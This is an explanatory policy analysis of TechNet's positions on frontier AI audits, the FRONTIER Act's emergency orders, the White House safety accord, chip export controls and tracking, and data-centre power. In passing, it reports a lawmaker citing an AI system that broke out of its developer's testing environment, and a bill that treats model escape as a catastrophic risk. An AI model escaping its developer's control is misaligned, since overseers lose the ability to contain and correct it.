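| A non-regulatory center at NIST | CAISI gets $100 million a year and licenses auditors | A new Commerce under secretary licenses auditors |

The June draft would have given TechNet the well-funded, permanent CAISI it had wanted since 2024, but would also have made CAISI regulate auditors. The FRONTIER Act gives that role to a separate office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the new office would be unprepared for the job and have fewer resources than CAISI would have had under the draft.

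The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come closest to the shutdown requirements that TechNet opposes. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Secretary could limit an order to certain uses, and would have to list the conditions for lifting it. The order would also apply to modified versions of the model, whoever made them, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. A startup could therefore lose the model its product depends on, which is the kind of downstream effect TechNet warns about.

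TechNet did not object to any of these clauses in its statements on the two bills. On the June draft, it said Americans "rightly want confidence" that companies are developing AI responsibly, with suitable safeguards, transparency and accountability. It took no position on the audits. TechNet called the draft FRONTIER Act "a constructive starting point" and said that the country needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks and that it looked forward to working with the sponsors. It did not mention audits or emergency orders.

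This silence is weak evidence that TechNet has changed its mind. A lobbying group that hopes to amend a bill has good reason to stay on friendly terms with its sponsors. The heaviest duties would also apply to very few companies, and most TechNet members would not face them. They would cover only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

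### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They agreed to adopt internal controls, work with an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls are effective, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

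In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reported on 6 December that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

The accord is consistent with TechNet's principles, which oppose only mandatory audits, but it weakens the reasons for that opposition. An auditor can leak a trade secret or write an inaccurate report in a voluntary audit too, and OpenAI and Anthropic, both TechNet members, have accepted that risk.

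### Whether voluntary access would last

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that a company that finds a serious problem just before a release has a strong reason to limit what outsiders see, and that a voluntary system allows it to do so. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, says the gap between what AI models can do and people's ability to control them is growing. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She said in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors". The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

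TechNet's side can point to a good record of participation in 2026, when companies agreed to government testing before release, and then to outside audits, although no law required them to. Compulsion may also lead companies that fear penalties to share only what the law requires.

So far, these arrangements have mostly shown that companies will sign up. Continuing to cooperate will be harder when a finding would delay a profitable model, perhaps while a rival releases its own. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether companies do so if the White House keeps its review process secret. Coverage is also uneven, since Microsoft signed a testing agreement in May but is not among the accord's six companies. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board under the accord, whereas the FRONTIER Act would also give them to the government and provide redacted copies to the public.

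### Whether audit standards are ready

TechNet is right that the science of testing AI is unfinished. NIST's *Outline* of its testing standard explains that specific methods were put in an appendix partly because some of them lacked maturity. TechNet's request for common metrics and a severity scale also implies that the science is unfinished. But in the same comment, TechNet told NIST that many leading developers among its members already use "industry-approved and science-backed" methods. If the methods are good enough for companies to rely on when they release a model, an outside auditor could at least check that the companies applied them properly.

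The FRONTIER Act separates two kinds of examination that TechNet treats as one. Each large developer would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether it followed that framework. Auditors would need access and competence more than settled science, since they would be comparing the company's conduct with its own promises. Licensed assessments of the very largest developers would evaluate whether the framework is adequate to control catastrophic risk. TechNet's objection is much stronger for these assessments, because there is no agreed measure of how much risk remains after a company takes precautions.

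The bill would license assessors without fixing their methods in law. Each would submit its own benchmarks and methods for approval, and could lose its license if they became obsolete. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that this keeps the law flexible as models and best practices change. The duty would begin only after the government had licensed an assessor with capacity for the work, so it would not start if nobody qualified. The weakness is that the government would have to decide which methods are adequate before the field agrees, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* gives reasons to doubt that the new office could do this well.

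TechNet wants standards to be set before audits begin. The six companies in the accord are on course to hire auditors in December, before settling their control standards in January. If those audits leak secrets or produce wrong findings, they will support TechNet's warning, but if they go well, it will be harder to argue that a law requiring them is premature.

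## Export controls on AI chips and power for data centers

TechNet argues that export controls should target specific security risks and that the United States should agree on them with its allies. It says that if the controls are too broad, foreign buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers and help those suppliers catch up. It also wants governments to approve power plants, transmission lines and data centers faster.

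### The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. Under the rule, 18 close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few limits, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy hardly any. Most other countries, including India, Israel, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, faced national caps. The administration intended the caps to stop China from getting chips through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

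In a 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, TechNet asked for a review of the rule. It argued that the caps were too low for countries in the middle group, some of which had the money to build computing industries without American parts. China could then buy from those suppliers too, which would defeat the rule's purpose. TechNet preferred security agreements between governments, with clear standards that a country could meet to get more chips.

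TechNet also urged Lutnick to close loopholes in the export controls, fund BIS properly and find ways to monitor the global flow of advanced chips. It suggested treating Chinese AI like Huawei, the telecoms company that the first Trump administration cut off from much US technology.

The warning about new suppliers is more convincing over a decade than over a year or two. Only a few companies can make these chips, and they have struggled to keep up with demand, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A country that hit its cap in 2025 could not have quickly found another supplier as good.

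On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. This went further than TechNet had requested, since TechNet had wanted to keep some parts, such as easier licensing for allied countries and more flexibility on small orders.

The administration also took up an idea from TechNet's March 2025 comment, which proposed official programs for exporting American AI, with incentives and security standards. In July, Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, models, software and security. TechNet's members sell nearly everything in these packages. The government can help with financing and diplomacy.

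### The "frontier model" rule in the October comment

In October 2025 TechNet complained to OSTP about a BIS interim final rule on exports of "frontier models". TechNet called the rule an important safeguard, but said it covered open-source models, discouraged harmless research, and defined frontier models mainly by size, parameter count or training compute.

The description best fits the diffusion rule, which put export controls on model weights as well as chips, but it gets several points wrong. The rule's threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, the same figure California later used in SB 53, and it had no test for parameter count. The rule controlled only models whose weights had not been published. BIS had stopped enforcing it five months earlier.

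TechNet's complaint also conflicts with its letter to Lutnick. In the letter, TechNet asked Commerce to remove the distinction between open and closed models, which exempted the open ones. It also praised the rule for judging exports by country instead of by end use, but in its October comment it asked BIS to consider end use and the user's intent. The letter was mainly about chips and the comment mainly about models, which may explain part of the difference.

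OSTP had asked which federal rules were hindering AI, and the diffusion rule was no longer one of them. But TechNet's advice could still be useful for the replacement rule that BIS had promised.

### How the Chip Security Act would track chips

A company in Malaysia can legally buy a rack of AI servers and then ship it to China, and the chipmaker may never find out. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to detect when advanced chips sent abroad are diverted like this. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical checks, including periodic inspections of the buyer's site.

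Another option is a location ping. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Pings from several servers can narrow the location further, usually to a single country. The ping does not reveal what the chip is computing or who is renting it.

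TechNet objects that foreign governments could see such checks as letting the U.S. government permanently monitor computers on their soil, even if no user data leaves the building. They might respond by requiring local equipment, and Chinese vendors could advertise that their products come without American monitoring. TechNet also says that the technology is largely untested at scale, that many secure data centers have no outside connection, and that a rushed security feature could give hackers a new way in. It would prefer more spending on enforcement and intelligence, and wants experts to agree on standards before Congress writes a mandate.

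The March version of the bill answers some of these objections. An inspector can count chips in a data center that has no internet connection, and the bill requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law. The sovereignty objection is harder to answer, because a host government may object to American inspectors even more than to pings. But TechNet had asked Lutnick for ways to monitor the global flow of chips, and any effective method would give Washington information about equipment in other countries.

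The claim that tracking is untested has also weakened. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mandates "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, could carry out the mandates. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing.

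On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The requirement may affect Nebius, a TechNet member headquartered in Amsterdam.

Rehman thinks the bill is too weak. Smugglers can prepare for checks that come at regular intervals, so she wants inspections to be random or at very short notice.

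### The GAIN AI Act and the 2026 defense bill

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act in 2025. It would have required chipmakers to certify that they had offered advanced chips to American customers first before they could get a license to sell them to China or another country of concern. TechNet opposes this "right of first refusal" in its 2026 principles but gives no reason there. One plausible objection is that chipmakers plan production far ahead and would have to keep foreign orders waiting while American buyers decided. The argument for the bill is that, during a shortage, every chip sold to China is one an American startup or university cannot buy.

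The Senate included the act in its version of the 2025 defense bill, but Congress removed it after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. A January 2026 BIS rule kept part of the idea. It lets companies apply to sell to China Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell, subject to security and supply requirements.

Lawmakers are now using the 2026 defense bill to advance three other measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the first moves to add them in July. Senate Banking Chairman Tim Scott backed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Leaders in both chambers had already agreed to the measures, and Scott's was the last approval they needed. The table draws on Faisal's account of the bills.

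| Bill | What it would do | TechNet's position | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers the first chance at chips meant for China | Opposes a right of first refusal | Dropped from the 2025 defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad | Opposes the mandate | Due to join the 2026 defense bill |
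| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block other licenses | Opposes technical limits on chip sales in statute | Due to join the 2026 defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for allies to adopt similar controls | Wants controls aligned with allies | Due to join the 2026 defense bill |

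Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures have a good chance of passing. They were not yet law on 7 December, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was urging the Senate to pass them without delay. Before a House committee considered several export bills, TechNet said it was concerned that some would hurt American competitiveness, but did not name them.

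TechNet has a good argument against fixing technical limits in statute. After the United States set performance limits for chip exports in 2022, Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China, and BIS took a year to restrict those too. Congress would probably take longer. Supporters of the AI Overwatch Act worry that an administration can also loosen rules quickly. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The choice depends partly on whether one trusts Congress or the president more with these decisions.

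### Whether chip sales help or hurt China

TechNet's argument depends on foreign sales weakening Chinese chipmakers. When a data center runs on American chips, Huawei loses a potential customer and has less money and experience for its next design. Advocates of tighter controls think that China's government will support its chipmakers regardless of what American companies sell, and that selling to China mainly gives its AI developers, and possibly its military, more computing power immediately. Banks makes this case in Congress, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has supported both the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act.

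Evidence of smuggling gives some support to tighter controls, because buyers in China would have little reason to take the risk if they could get enough equally good chips at home. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. That estimate is very uncertain, and location checks would help to narrow it.

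Smuggling also shows that chips get past existing controls, which supports TechNet's request for more enforcement. But neither border enforcement nor location checks would stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay outside China. In his opening statement, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

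The chip shortage weakens the case for selling to China now, because chipmakers can usually sell the chips China cannot buy to other customers. If supply catches up with demand, lost sales will matter more. Little evidence yet shows whether controls have made China's chip industry stronger in the long run, since China was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2022 and probably would have continued without them.

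TechNet has a much better case for looser limits on chip sales to countries such as India and Brazil. Those sales give China computing power only if someone moves the chips there or rents them to a Chinese company. Reliable tracking would make this easier to detect, which could justify looser limits.

TechNet's members disagree about chip export controls. In April 2025, Anthropic published *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, which defended the diffusion rule and asked the government to strengthen it. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud division supported the GAIN AI Act. The act would help cloud companies, which need chips, by giving American buyers priority, whereas chipmakers want to be able to sell to anyone.

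### Power for data centers

In March 2025 TechNet warned that training a leading AI model could take around five gigawatts of power within five years. The figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and is about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, estimated that the largest site operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. That is less than a fifth of the projection, and the largest site would have to double in power about every year and a half to reach five gigawatts by early 2030. A company might never need that much power in one place, because it could spread one training run over several sites.

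The administration wanted much of what TechNet requested, and its AI Action Plan called for faster permits, a larger grid and more nuclear power.

| TechNet's request in 2025 | Federal action |
|---|---|
| Faster permits, with deadlines for agencies | In July 2025 Trump ordered quicker federal reviews for large data centers and the power equipment they need |
| Faster connections to the grid | In October 2025 the Energy Secretary told federal regulators to consider standard rules for connecting large power users |
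| More nuclear power, including small reactors | In May 2025 Trump ordered an 18-month limit on licensing decisions for new reactors |
| AI Economic Zones with quick permits, favorable land rules and research hubs | In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four federal sites for AI data centers and power plants |
| A longer tax credit for chip factories | Congress raised the credit from 25% to 35% in July 2025, but still required construction to begin by the end of 2026 |

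The federal sites only partly match the AI Economic Zones. TechNet wanted local, state and federal governments to set up the zones with industry, and suggested that public universities could buy some of the computing power to train students.

TechNet attributed more than 90 projects and $500 billion in private investment to the chip factory tax credit and related incentives. Many of these factories also received federal grants, and some companies would have built in the United States anyway, so the figures do not show the effect of the credit alone.

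In June 2026 TechNet endorsed nine bills, two of them about energy infrastructure. The SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025, would narrow federal environmental reviews and give opponents of a project 150 days to sue. The High-Capacity Grid Act would support modernizing the grid and expanding transmission capacity. The other seven bills covered research, education, workers' skills, small businesses and government data.

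TechNet and the administration disagree more about which kinds of power to build. In its 2026 principles, TechNet asks for investment in new renewable energy and for tax credits that treat all energy technologies alike. The July 2025 tax law had already shortened the credits for wind and solar while keeping them longer for nuclear power. Solar farms are usually much quicker to build than reactors, so shortening the solar credits makes it harder to add power as quickly as TechNet wants.

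### Electricity bills and local control

A utility that builds a power line or plant for a data center often spreads part of the cost among all its customers. If the data center uses less power than expected, or never opens, households can pay for equipment they did not need.

Expected data centers can also raise prices before they are built. In PJM, the power market that covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., power plants receive payments for promising to be available. These payments rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27. PJM's independent monitor attributed about $9 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centers.

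TechNet's answer is to build more. It says the private sector has the money for the necessary data centers and power plants but slow approvals are holding it back, and that every community should benefit from a cheaper and more reliable grid. More supply should lower prices eventually, but a data center can open years before a new transmission line is ready. TechNet would answer the objection more directly by saying that data centers should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they require, but its energy principles do not include this.

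In March 2025 TechNet also recommended efficiency programs such as ENERGY STAR, partly because electricity that households save could go to data centers. Efficient appliances lower a family's bill, but the family might reasonably object if the electricity it saved went to a data center that pushed prices back up.

The dispute over local control is mainly about transmission lines. States normally decide whether to approve them, and a state that a line only crosses may get little of the electricity despite hosting the towers. One state can therefore block a line that would help several others. Federal regulators approve interstate gas pipelines directly, but they can overrule a state on a transmission line only in corridors that the Energy Department has designated. TechNet wants federal agencies to have more authority over transmission lines.

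Opponents reply that state and local governments should decide, because the people who live beside a power line or data center bear the noise, the loss of land and sometimes the strain on water supplies. TechNet says that federal agencies should work with those governments, and that federal action should prevent "discriminatory state practices" where necessary. It does not explain how to tell discrimination from an ordinary refusal, such as a county turning down every large industrial project, which can delay a data center just as long.
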